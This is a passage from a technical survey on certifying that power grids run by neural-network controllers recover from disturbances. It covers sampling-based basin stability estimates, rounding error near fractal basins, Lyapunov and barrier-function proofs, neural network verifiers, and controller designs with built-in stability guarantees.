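The penalty grows slowly, and even with a million candidates the bound would be only 0.17 per cent. But if the training process itself adjusts the network to the test disturbances, it chooses among so many possible networks that the formula no longer gives a bound below 100 per cent. Testing the chosen controller once more on 10,000 fresh disturbances solves this problem. If the controller passes, the bound is 0.03 per cent again.

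*Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) compares controllers from the same 100 starting states. This makes the comparison fair, but success from all 100 states is weaker evidence for the winner than it would be for a controller tested alone. Some of the networks had learned the ideal control very accurately and still failed to stabilise the system consistently.

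### When the simulation itself may be wrong

So far every simulation has been assumed to give the right answer. Computers round numbers, and near the edge of a region of attraction a rounding error can push the simulated path across to the wrong side. If the edge is a smooth curve, this hardly matters. Let ε be the error in a starting state and f the fraction of starting states whose outcome is uncertain as a result. For a smooth edge f is proportional to ε, so ten times the precision leaves a tenth of the uncertainty. Some edges are fractal, which means that they stay intricate at every magnification. For these,

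$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 1.$$

With α = 0.1, cutting the uncertain fraction to a tenth would take ten billion times the precision.

Schultz and colleagues wanted to know whether basin stability survives this. Their first test was a pendulum with the same damping as the generator, driven by a force that changes direction periodically:

$$\phi' = \omega, \qquad \omega' = \tfrac{7}{4}\cos t - 0.1\,\omega - \sin\phi.$$

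The pendulum has four main attractors, two in which it swings and two in which it keeps rotating. Their basins are so entangled that a point on the edge of one also lies on the edge of others. Schultz and colleagues repeated the simulations while limiting every value in the calculation to a fixed number of significant digits, up to 16. Several of the 50 fixed starting states led to different attractors at different precisions. They then estimated the basin stability of each attractor from 1,000 random states. Precision had no systematic effect on these estimates, and most stayed within one standard error of the estimate at the highest precision, probably because errors in individual outcomes went in opposite directions and roughly cancelled in the average.

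Their second test was harder. A basin is riddled if every disc around any of its points, however small, contains a substantial share of points that end up somewhere else. When several basins riddle one another in this way, mathematicians call them intermingled. Schultz and colleagues took a known example, the map

$$z \mapsto z^2 - (1+\lambda i)\,\bar z, \qquad \lambda = 1.02871376822,$$

where z is a complex number and z̄ its conjugate. It has three attractors with intermingled basins. Over a large box around all three, the estimates differed from the most precise one by up to 50 per cent, with no pattern that would allow a correction. In a smaller region that contained no attractor they differed by up to about 20 per cent. Close to one of the attractors they were almost steady again, because nearly all points there belong to its own basin.

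A practical way to check for rounding error is to estimate basin stability at both high and low precision, for instance with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. The difference between the two results is a rough estimate of the rounding error. If it is smaller than the standard error from sampling, rounding does not matter. The check takes little computation, but it is least informative when no run fails at either precision, because the difference and the estimated standard error are then both zero.

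Intricate basins occur in grid models. Halekotte, Vanselow and Feudel (2021), in *Transient chaos enforces uncertainty in the British power grid*, disturbed single nodes of a British grid model and found that the outcome can be highly uncertain, and that the uncertainty varies strongly from place to place. Riddled basins are more worrying, but the evidence for them comes from other systems. *Frustration induced transient chaos, fractal and riddled basins* (2019) reports them in coupled oscillators, close to settings at which the motion is chaotic. A neural policy could make basins more intricate, since such policies often produce chaotic motion, according to Young and Pugeault (2026) in *GIFT*. Plotting a slice of the state space helps reveal intricate basins, but recognising riddled ones automatically remains an open problem, as Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2026) note in *From Basins to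 Safe Sets*.

The estimated recovery rate also depends on when the simulation stops. In *Predicting Basin Stability of Power Grids using Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Nauck, Lindner and colleagues stop after 500 units of time and count the grid as recovered if every node's speed deviation is then below 0.1. Occasionally a grid recovered only later, and they counted it as a failure. This errs on the safe side, and no operator would wait that long for a grid to recover.

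### The cost of sampling

A larger grid does not require more runs per estimate, but each run takes longer. The 2021 study needed about 45 hours on one processor for a grid of 100 nodes with 10,000 runs per node, or 0.16 seconds per run. *Towards dynamic stability analysis of sustainable power grids using graph neural networks* (Nauck, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) reports 127,000 processor hours for a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 1,910 nodes. At 1,000 runs per node, that is about four minutes per run, roughly 1,500 times as long for a grid with 19 times as many nodes. The whole data set, which also includes 20,000 smaller synthetic grids, took about 700,000 processor hours.

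At these speeds, the three million runs needed for a bound of one in a million would take about 135 processor hours on the smaller grid and 200,000 on the Texas model. A large computing centre could complete the Texas runs for one controller and one distribution, but could not repeat them for each of 1,910 nodes or after every round of training. Both grid models are also very simple, since every node obeys the same equation as the single generator.

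Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs by looking for failures where they are likely. In importance sampling, the analyst draws disturbances from a different distribution g that favours dangerous ones, and then corrects for the bias:

$$q = \int F(x)\,\frac{\rho(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx$$

Here F(x) is 1 if the system fails from x and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the original distribution. Suppose failures have a probability of 0.0001 under ρ, but 1 per cent of the states drawn from g lead to failure, with the same relative probabilities as under ρ. Then 10,000 runs using g give about 100 failures and a relative error of 10 per cent. Plain sampling needs a million runs to reach the same error.

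Splitting, another such method, works in stages. If one disturbance in ten carries the system past a first warning level, one in ten of those carries it past a second, and so on, the probability of passing the sixth level is one in a million. Each stage needs only enough runs to measure a probability of one in ten.

Both methods depend on a good guess about where failures lie or how they develop. If g almost never draws from some region where the controller fails, the analyst gets a low failure rate with a small apparent error. Engineers have good guesses for ordinary generators, but a neural network may fail where nobody would think to look, so analysts still need to do some plain sampling as well.

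A related idea is to learn where the edge of the basin lies and focus the simulations there. According to the 2021 study, Che and colleagues reduce the effort of calculating basin stability by using active learning, in which the computer picks the next state to simulate.

### Predicting the rate instead

Nauck and co-authors have trained graph neural networks, which work directly on a network of nodes and lines, to predict a grid's basin stability without simulating that grid. The input is the list of lines and a value for each node, +1 if it produces power and −1 if it consumes power. Each layer mixes a node's values with those of its neighbours, so after several layers a node's values also depend on nodes several lines away. The output is one basin stability per node, which training brings close to the simulated value.

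In the 2023 study, the best neural networks explained 88 per cent of the variation in simulated recovery rates between nodes on new grids of 100 nodes. One of them, trained only on such grids, explained 83 per cent on the Texas model. A linear regression on standard measures of grid structure did worse there than guessing the average. About 95 per cent of this neural network's predictions were within 0.1 of the simulated value. A prediction takes less than a second. Nauck and colleagues estimate that simulations of similar accuracy would need 100 runs per node, which would take 530 days on one processor for the Texas model.

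A predicted rate is still not a certificate, most basically because the prediction does not take the controller as an input. All the training grids had the same simple droop control at every node. If a neural policy controls some of the nodes instead, the closed loop changes but the prediction stays the same. Including the policy would require simulating many grids under its control and training again, which brings back the computation that the prediction was supposed to avoid.

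The accuracy is also far too low for certification. An error of 0.1 is a hundred thousand times larger than a failure rate of one in a million, and unlike a sampling error, it has no guaranteed bound on a new grid. Two of the network designs in the 2023 study each scored 88 per cent on 100-node grids, but on the Texas model one scored 83 per cent and the other 64, and nobody could have predicted from the first scores which would do better.

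In their 2026 study of stability landscapes, Nauck, Zhu and colleagues went into more detail, predicting which small disturbances at which nodes are most likely to be fatal. For each grid, they compared the 20 most critical cells according to the prediction with the 20 according to simulation. The overlap, measured as the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.41 and 0.60, or about 12 to 15 of the 20. When they trained on 20-node grids and tested on 100-node grids, it fell to between 0.32 and 0.40, or about 10 or 11. This measure counts only exact matches, although a neighbouring cell is sometimes almost as good an answer. The predictions are valuable for deciding what to simulate first, which is the use the researchers propose, but they miss too many of the critical cells to serve as a list of dangers.

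Predictions can also indicate dangers that do not exist. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning*, Hashima and colleagues trained a network to estimate the risk of voltage collapse on a four-bus system, because ordinary sampling is too slow when fast and slow processes interact. The estimated risk rose with generator output, as expected, but it also had local peaks, which they attributed to approximation errors in the network. These errors were visible because the true risk surface ought to be smooth. An equally large underestimate where the risk is high would be more dangerous and might not look odd.

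### Recovery rates for learned controllers

Almost none of this work has been applied to neural controllers. No published study seems to report basin stability for a power grid or any other system run by a neural controller, though comparable measurements may exist under other names.

The closest study is probably Xu and Tran's *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tested controllers for a pendulum balanced on a cart. They trained one small network on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified linear model, then simulated both for 40 seconds from a wide range of starting states. A run succeeded if the pendulum was nearly upright in the final second and the cart had never moved more than 0.2 metres from the centre, so the measure is closer to constrained basin stability. On the detailed model, the network trained on it succeeded from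 57 per cent of 80,979 starting states, and the network trained on the linear model succeeded from 20 per cent. The second network's success rate was 33 per cent on the linear model.

The standard error formula, which would give less than 0.2 percentage points for each of these figures, does not apply here. Xu and Tran started with 5,000 random states, then searched in widening neighbourhoods around the ones that had worked to find the outer edge of the region. The final set is therefore not a sample from any fixed distribution, and 57 per cent does not estimate a probability of recovery. The search also left a gap near the upright position, where they assume the controller works because it works in the surrounding states. That assumption is reasonable, but the controller will meet those states most often, and they would have been the easiest to test. The comparison between the two networks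 is more convincing than the percentages because both faced the same states. It also agrees with the laboratory results, where only the network trained on the detailed model balanced the pendulum reliably.

Researchers who know basin stability well have judged learned grid controllers by other measures. Jürgen Kurths, who helped introduce basin stability, co-wrote Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*. The paper's neural policy responds to the loss of a line by changing how easily power flows through others. On the 54-node British model, it reduced the average variation in frequency between nodes over the ten seconds after a fault by about 53 per cent. In one mild case, it slightly increased the variation.

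They tested all 105 single-line faults that don't split the grid, so the recovery rate for this list has no sampling error and needs no bound like 3/N. When the possible disturbances can be listed, testing every one is better than sampling. But the policy was trained on these same faults, and the list does not include two faults at once. A natural addition would have been a recovery rate over random starting states or combinations of faults, estimated with the same simulator.

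Sampled trajectories can also provide more than a recovery rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) replaces the usual point-by-point check of a Lyapunov function with a single inequality that can be checked on samples. A finite number of trajectories of finite length is then enough to guarantee stability with a stated probability. This stability is an average over random trajectories, so the guarantee does not cover every starting state.

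## Can recovery be proved for every state in a region?

A region contains infinitely many starting states, so simulations cannot cover them all. A Lyapunov function, if one can be found, can prove recovery from all of them without computing any trajectories. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892. The function is lowest at the operating state and falls along every trajectory, so the system cannot settle anywhere else.

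### The Lyapunov conditions

Write the closed loop as x′ = f(x), with x* the operating state. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region D around x* if

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V'(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0,$$

where the two inequalities hold for every other x in D. ∇V is the vector of slopes of V, so V′ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. It follows from the equations without solving them.

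These conditions do not guarantee that all of D lies in the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still falling, and nothing is known about V outside D. They do guarantee it for a level set, meaning all states around x* with V ≤ c, if c is small enough that the set lies inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c. V keeps falling along the trajectory everywhere except at x*, so the trajectory converges to x*.

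### The energy of the generator

For the single generator with no controller, physics supplies the function. With ds the stable angle of 30 degrees, take

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - P(d-d_s) - K(\cos d - \cos d_s).$$

The first term is kinetic energy and the rest is potential energy. Differentiating gives

$$V' = w\,(P - 0.1w - K\sin d) - Pw + Kw\sin d = -0.1\,w^2.$$

Every term in V′ cancels except the damping term, which is zero whenever w = 0, so V′ satisfies the third condition only weakly. That is enough here because a machine that stops anywhere except at an equilibrium immediately starts moving again.

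The potential energy rises from 30 degrees to a peak at 150 degrees, the unstable equilibrium, and falls beyond it. With P = 1 and K = 2, the height of the peak is −2.09 + 3.46 = 1.37. A machine that starts on the near side with less energy than this can't get over the peak, so it must return. At 30 degrees all the energy is kinetic, so the condition w²/2 < 1.37 allows a speed deviation of up to 1.65 in either direction. For a machine at rest, the safe angles run from −39 to 150 degrees.

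The same energy limit, 1.37, can be used to check whether the machine will recover from a fault. If the line opens for one unit of time, the machine's energy is 0.63 when the line closes, which is below the limit, so it will recover. The energy reaches 1.37 after an outage of about 1.38 units, close to the critical clearing time of about 1.4 found in simulation.

### Why the proved region is smaller than the true one

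In simulation, the generator recovers from speed jumps between about −2.0 and 1.8, but the proof only covers jumps up to 1.65 in either direction. The gap arises because the critical energy doesn't account for the energy that damping will remove after the jump. A forward jump of 1.8 starts with an energy of 1.62, but damping removes about 0.25 on the way to the peak at 150 degrees, leaving the generator with slightly too little energy to pass it. After a backward jump, the generator travels further before it reaches the peak, so damping removes more energy and the gap is larger.

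*Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the true boundary, under certain technical assumptions, as all the states that lead to an unstable equilibrium or an unstable repeating swing on the boundary. For the generator, these are the states from which it would come to rest at exactly 150 degrees. They form a curve that follows the machine's trajectories, and the level set touches that curve only at the 150-degree equilibrium.

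Wu and colleagues computed such boundaries for one system with two machines and two systems with three, using a reduced model that keeps only the angles. The results are numerical approximations, so they do not prove recovery. As systems get larger, finding all the unstable equilibria soon takes too much computation.

An exact formula for the energy function exists for simplified networks without losses, but in a network with losses engineers have to approximate part of the energy numerically, and the approximation may rise where it should fall. Sum-of-squares programming, another established method, uses convex optimisation to search for a polynomial V. The computation it requires grows steeply with the number of variables, and it needs polynomial equations, so engineers have to approximate the sine.

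Adding a controller to the generator changes the rate to V′ = −0.1w² − w·u(w). The proof still works for any controller that draws power when the machine runs fast and either feeds power in or does nothing when it runs slow. Plain droop, the two battery controllers, and the network that copies droop only up to a speed deviation of 1 all meet this condition. Certifying such a network only requires checking the sign of one output over a range of one input, and designers can also build the network so that its output always has the correct sign.

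But the energy proof gives the same limit of 1.65 for all of these controllers, so it can't show that one battery controller tolerates a forward jump of 2.1 and the other only 1.8.

The sign condition is also easy to break. If the network outputs 0.01 instead of zero at w = 0, and about the same nearby, V rises for small negative speeds. This offset also shifts the operating state slightly, so the proof needs a new V centred on the new state.

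### Training a network to be the Lyapunov function

Where no formula is available, a neural network can serve as V. This is a second network, separate from the controller. It takes the state as input and outputs one number, and training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the loss

$$L = V(x^*)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi\big(-V(x_i)\big) + \frac{1.5}{N}\sum_i \phi\big(V'(x_i)\big),$$

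where φ is a smooth version of max(0, ·), so a sample costs a lot only if V is negative there or rises.

A low loss at the samples doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold between them, so a second program, the verifier, tries to prove them for every state in the region. If it finds a state that violates a condition, the learner adds this counterexample to the training data and tries again. This repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. If it never does, we can't tell whether the closed loop is stable.

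One system that Yarbrough and colleagues tested is stable everywhere but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. An early candidate Lyapunov function with eight neurons split the region into 16 pieces and failed in ten of them. These failures came from flaws in the candidate, and further training removed them.

Verification is the hard part because, as Yarbrough and colleagues prove, checking either inequality for a piecewise linear network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. The three main kinds of verifier handle this differently.

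### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver searches the region for a state where V′ ≥ 0. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists, so V falls everywhere in the region.

Grid equations contain sines, which many solvers don't support. The solver dReal does, but it works with a tolerance δ. It reports either that no violating state exists or that one exists once the constraints are loosened by δ. The second result leaves open whether any state violates the original condition. V′ approaches zero near the operating state, so the loosened constraints can always be satisfied there, and users have to exclude a small neighbourhood of that state from the check.

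Such compromises can matter. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran five earlier pipelines, not all of them based on solvers, and rechecked their results under exact conditions. The pipelines had produced certificates for 19 of 51 systems, and 11 of these passed the recheck. Of the other eight, four relied on a δ answer and four failed.

Their own method has a language model write V as a formula and passes whatever the solvers can't settle to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It verified 81 of 105 systems. Solvers alone could verify the certificates for all 41 polynomial systems among those 81, but for only 18 of the other 40. Raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition added only one system. The equations for a generator or inverter on a line contain a sine, which puts them in the harder, non-polynomial group.

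### Bound propagation with branching

A verifier of the second kind encloses the function it checks between simple bounds. The best known is alpha-beta-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains it for control engineers. The verifier replaces every nonlinear step in the calculation of V′, including those in the controller and the physics, with a straight line above and a straight line below. It then works back from the output to the input, combining these lines into one linear bound that holds over a whole box of states. If the worst value of the bound has the right sign, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again.

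Cutting helps because the bounding lines fit more closely on smaller boxes. For example, the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, outputs max(0, z). For z between −1 and 1, it lies between the lines 0 and (z + 1)/2, which are 0.5 apart at z = 0. Cutting the range at zero removes this gap because the ReLU is a straight line on each half. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

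The method works on boxes, while the proof of recovery needs a level set. Li and colleagues therefore check the following statement for every state in a box:

$$V' \le -\kappa V \quad\text{or}\quad V > c_2 \quad\text{or}\quad V < c_1,$$

with κ > 0. They also check that wherever the level set V ≤ c₂ meets the edge of the box, the motion points inwards. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the small set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The last step to the operating state needs a separate argument, for instance from small-disturbance analysis. The generator's energy fails this stricter test, because V′ = 0 whenever w = 0, so even the single generator needs a slightly different V here.

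### Enumerating the linear pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of polygons (polytopes in higher dimensions) and is linear on each. Hyperlyve finds every piece inside the box by starting in one and crossing its faces into the neighbouring pieces. Because V is linear on each piece, its lowest value there is at a corner, so checking the corners proves that V is positive. The slopes of V are also constant on each piece, so V′ is a fixed combination of the system's equations, and the program only has to bound those equations. The check excludes a neighbourhood around the operating state with a radius of one millionth.

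Yarbrough and colleagues compared complete pipelines, each of which learns and verifies its own function, with a limit of one hour per run:

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Satisfiability solver (FOSSIL) | Alpha-beta-CROWN pipeline | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 703 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | No | Timeout | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | Timeout | No usable certificate | 3,194 s |
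| Epidemic on a network | 5 | No | 112 s | Not run | 10 s |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | No | Timeout | Not run | 77 s |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The robot arm has four variables and took 53 minutes, while the epidemic model has ten and took just over a minute. The arm's equations are more strongly nonlinear, and its controller has four layers of 64 neurons. Most of the 53 minutes went into repeated rounds of training and checking. Given a finished function for the arm, Hyperlyve verified it in 143 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time after an hour.

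The columns do not all establish the same thing. The alpha-beta-CROWN pipeline proves a region of attraction. Hyperlyve checks that V is positive and falls throughout a given box, which Yarbrough and colleagues count as certifying the whole box. But trajectories can leave a box. Their first test system is

$$x_1' = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad x_2' = -x_2$$

on a box that extends from −10 to 10 in both variables. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back. The system does recover, but a check on the box can't establish that, because V could do anything outside it. A proof of recovery also needs the largest level set that fits inside the box, which may be much smaller. The reported tests do not include this step.

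Hyperlyve also assumes that the equations have continuous slopes. The two controllers in the table meet this condition because they use smooth activation functions, but a ReLU controller or a hard limit on power would not. Researchers have found ways to extend energy functions to systems with limiters.

### The 2026 verification competition

Neural network verifiers compete every year on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, with alpha-beta-CROWN first overall, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was likely to lower a tool's score.

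The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, proposed by the alpha-beta-CROWN team, tests Lyapunov stability for a drone flying in a vertical plane under a neural controller. The task is to prove that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout randomly chosen rings c₁ < V < c₂. The team replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that more tools could handle the problem. A successful proof therefore applies to this approximation, and extends to the drone only with a bound on the difference between the two.

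The overall ranking is weak evidence about Lyapunov proofs, because every benchmark counts equally and many of them concern image classifiers. The one power system benchmark, ml4acopf, is about whether a neural network's proposed settings for power stations respect the limits on voltage and line flow. It does not model change over time, so it does not cover recovery.

Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers implicitly model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the limit may depend on the computer. A cautious certificate would require V to fall by more than the rounding error.

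### Staying within limits

Sometimes it is enough to prove that the system never leaves a safe set. A set that no trajectory leaves is called forward-invariant, and every level set inside D is an example. For the generator, all states around 30 degrees with an energy below 0.031 form such a set. Inside it, the speed deviation never exceeds 0.25, the typical limit in a large grid, and the angle stays within about 11 degrees of the operating state. This proves that the generator stays within these limits forever, but only after small disturbances.

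A barrier function proves forward invariance without requiring return. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, with

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and on the edge it may not fall at all.

Regulators would normally receive a finished controller and could not retrain it to make the proof easier. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this case in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*. They treat the closed loop as a map from one control step to the next and use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that the map sends a box into itself. Real invariant sets are rarely box-shaped, so they first train an invertible network to transform the state space so that one of these sets becomes a box. They proved that an invariant set exists for all 45 of their test systems, while a baseline adapted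 from earlier work found none. This is a modest result, though, because a certificate would also have to show that the set contains the states that real faults produce.

### Proofs under noise

Loads and wind fluctuate constantly, so a real grid never follows its equations exactly. If the fluctuations have a known maximum, a worst-case argument still works. Li and colleagues give a version for systems that move in steps. Suppose V would shrink by at least a fraction κ in each step without the disturbance, and the disturbance adds at most v to it. If V starts at or below a level ρ, it stays there provided that v/κ ≤ ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance can add up to 0.1 in each step.

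For random noise with no useful maximum, mathematicians use supermartingales, which are quantities that do not rise on average. Let V be nonnegative, choose a small target set around the operating state, and require that everywhere outside it

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\big] \le V(x_t) - \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

V may rise in any single step, but it falls by at least ε per step on average. It can't fall below zero, so the expected number of steps before the system reaches the target is at most V(x₀)/ε. This number is finite, so the system reaches it with probability one. If V starts at 5 and ε is 0.01, the system takes at most 500 steps on average.

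The bound on the waiting time is more useful than the guarantee of recovery with probability one. Under Gaussian noise, however weak, even the runaway generator would return to synchronism with probability one, but it might take billions of years. A companion result limits the risk before recovery by showing that the chance of V reaching a level c before the system reaches the target is at most V(x₀)/c.

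Finding such a V is harder than without noise. The generator's energy doesn't qualify, because random changes in power add energy on average, while damping removes almost none when the machine is slow. If V is a neural network, the verifier also has to bound an average over all possible noise at every state.

### How large a power system?

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters*, trained neural Lyapunov functions and proved them valid for systems of one, three and four grid-forming inverters, which have two, four and six state variables respectively. Proofs for larger systems may exist, but six variables is far fewer than the 240 of a grid with 120 generators. The inverters follow a fixed rule that imitates a generator, so the proofs do not cover neural policies.

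Their verifier is simpler than the three kinds described above. It evaluates V′ on a fine mesh of points and checks that V′ is negative at each point by more than it could change between neighbouring points. Researchers have also used a finite mesh for railway power supply. At the spacing Liu and colleagues use for comparison, a full mesh has 1,600 points for two variables and 1.1 billion for six.

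For one inverter, the proved region covered 13.8 per cent of a test window. For the larger systems, the researchers measured two-dimensional slices, and coverage averaged 5.9 per cent for three inverters and 4.0 per cent for four. These are shares of a window the researchers chose, so they do not show how much of the true region of attraction the proof covers.

A single inverter obeys the generator's equation with P = 2 and K = 2.5, so the energy function can be compared with the neural one. The critical energy is then 0.43, and the level set covers about 60 per cent of the same window. The region where the classical calculation proves recovery is therefore more than four times as large as the neural function's. This is partly because Liu and colleagues trained and verified V only within a distance of 0.5 from the operating state, which limits their proved region to 20 per cent of the window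 at most. Neural functions are more useful in the networks of three and four inverters, where the lines have resistance and no exact energy formula is available.

Liu and colleagues then enlarge the regions to 44.6, 24.0 and 17.8 per cent by fitting a statistical model to at most 220 simulations per system. They call these larger regions certified too, but they are estimates with a confidence margin and could include a thin region of failure between the simulated points.

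### Combining proof with sampling

A proved region gives a lower limit on basin stability that has no sampling error. If the generator's speed jumps are uniformly distributed between −4 and 4, the proof guarantees recovery from 41 per cent of them, without exception, so basin stability is at least 0.41. The simulated value is 0.48 because sampling also counts recoveries from outside the proved region.

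In many dimensions, a proved region can be a good fit and still contain almost none of the true region's volume. If it reaches halfway to the edge of the true region in every direction, it contains a quarter of the true region with two variables, one part in 64 with six, and about one part in 10^72 with 240. A certificate's usefulness depends on how much of the disturbance distribution falls inside the proved region, and that share can be far larger because most disturbances are small.

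Proof and sampling work well together. Suppose a proof covers 99 per cent of disturbances by probability, and 10,000 simulations drawn only from the remaining 1 per cent all end in recovery. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate among those remaining disturbances is below 0.03 per cent, so the overall rate is below three in a million. Sampling alone would need a million simulations without a failure to give the same bound. The proof would also cover, without exception, the small disturbances that occur on a grid every day and that random sampling over a wide range hardly tests.

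## Can a controller be built or supervised so that the system must recover?

In the proofs so far, the controller was already finished and a Lyapunov function had to be found for it. Designers can also restrict the network before training so that a known Lyapunov function decreases no matter what the network learns. Or they can leave the network unrestricted and add a simpler device that overrides it in dangerous states.

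### Controllers that can only push the right way

In the energy proof for the single generator, the controller adds the term −w·u(w) to V′. This term is never positive if u(w) never has the opposite sign to w, and the proof uses no other property of u. A designer who enforces this sign condition can therefore train the network on any data, and retrain it later, without shrinking the proved region.

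A grid with several generators needs a slightly stronger condition. After a large consumer disconnects, such a grid settles at a higher frequency until slower controls bring it back. Call the new speed deviation w*. The energy now has to be measured from there, and the controller contributes

$$-(w-w^*)\,\big(u(w)-u(w^*)\big).$$

Because nobody knows w* in advance, this term must be zero or negative for every possible w*, which requires that u never decrease as w rises. The network that copies droop up to a deviation of 1 and then outputs zero has the right sign everywhere but fails this condition. If w* is 0.9 and a machine is at 1.1, the network's output falls from 0.09 at w* to zero at the machine's deviation. The controller then adds energy at a rate of 0.018, while damping removes only 0.004.

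Cui and colleagues build the stronger condition into the network. For positive deviations its output is

$$u(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j \max(0,\; w + b_j), \qquad 0 = b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots \ge b_m.$$

As w rises, the terms switch on one after another, and once l of them are on, the slope is q₁ + … + q_l. Training adjusts these slopes directly and keeps them from going negative. For example, if the slope is 0.1 for deviations up to 0.5 and 0.6 above that, a deviation of 1 gives u = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35. A mirror-image sum handles negative deviations. With enough terms, such a network can approximate any reasonably smooth increasing curve through zero, so the design excludes only curves that decrease somewhere.

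The proof holds for any inertia, line strength and grid layout, which makes it unusually tolerant of errors in grid data. However, it assumes lossless lines, constant voltages, generators fully described by their angle and speed, and inverters that respond instantly to the machine's true speed.

The theorem's region of attraction is too large, though. It includes every state in which connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart, with no limit on speed. The single generator is a limiting case of the same model, with one enormous machine at the other end of the line. Starting at 30 degrees with a speed deviation of 2, it meets the theorem's condition but still ends in the runaway if the controller is very weak. V falls as long as the angle stays within 90 degrees, but the trajectory leaves that range. The proof supports only a level set of V inside that range. For the generator, a level set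 that stops at 90 degrees allows speed jumps of up to about 1.17, compared with 1.65 for the full energy argument.

Cui and colleagues tested their design on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and ten generators, using more detailed generator equations than those in the proof. The loss was the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus a small penalty for control effort. Over random load changes, the best linear droop had a loss about 12.6 per cent higher than the monotone network's. An unrestricted network also appeared to train successfully, but it made the grid unstable in testing. The restriction did not worsen performance in this comparison, since the monotone network also had the lower training loss. However, these controllers react only to the present frequency at their own bus, so the design excludes controllers with memory or measurements from elsewhere, which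 might do better.

### Limits on slope

Networks with many inputs have no single direction in which to be monotone. A designer can still limit how steeply their output responds.

Near its operating state, the generator responds most strongly to power that oscillates at its natural frequency. At that frequency only the damping of 0.1 limits the response, so the speed oscillates with ten times the amplitude of the power. If the slope of the controller's response to speed stays between −0.1 and 0.1, a disturbance shrinks each time it passes around the loop and eventually dies out. Even a controller with the wrong sign can pass this test, because a slope that small is too weak to cancel the damping. The test limits the size of the slope whatever its sign, so strong droop, u = w, fails it, although the energy argument shows that strong droop is harmless.

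In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) treat the policy as an unknown function whose partial derivatives lie within stated bounds. They then use a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation over matrices) to check whether every such function keeps the closed loop's gain finite. A finite gain means that the total energy of the response is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the disturbance.

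On the 39-bus system, a single bound on the overall slope certified policies with slopes up to 0.4. Accounting for each controller seeing only some of the generators raised this limit to 0.6. Most individual slopes had kept the same sign during training, and including those signs in the analysis raised the limit to 1.1. In a typical test, the learned policies reduced the cost from the initial controller's 50.8 to 23.9. Training without the slope limit did slightly better at first, but after about 500 iterations performance deteriorated until the policy destabilised the system.

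The loss of performance is therefore small, but the certificate has gaps. It needs a controller that already stabilises the grid. It also relies on bounds on the slope of the sine that hold only within a certain range of angles, and a large fault could push the grid out of that range even if the gain is finite. Finally, the signs that raised the limit to 1.1 were observed during training. A certificate would need a proof that the trained network has these signs for every input, which a neural network verifier could attempt.

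### Certifying devices one at a time

The sign condition is a special case of passivity. A passive device never stores energy faster than it receives energy through its terminals. Dissipativity generalises this by requiring only that some storage function V satisfies

$$V' \le s(\text{input}, \text{output}),$$

where engineers may choose the supply rate s. For passivity it is input times output. If v = −u is the power that the controller feeds in, the generator satisfies V' = −0.1w² + vw ≤ vw, so it is passive. A controller with the right sign can only take energy out. Since passive devices remain passive when suitably connected, an engineer can check each one separately.

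Wang and colleagues let neural networks learn both V and the supply rate for inverters that imitate generators. Their supply rate is a quadratic function of the state x and the control u:

$$s = x^{T}Qx + 2x^{T}Su + u^{T}Ru.$$

The matrices Q, S and R may change with x. The controller picks the u that minimizes s, which is u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx. If this minimum is negative, V falls at every step and the system recovers. In simulation, one inverter regained synchronism after a short circuit of 0.23 seconds, and a group of four did so after one of 0.32 seconds. Without the learned controller, both systems lost synchronism.

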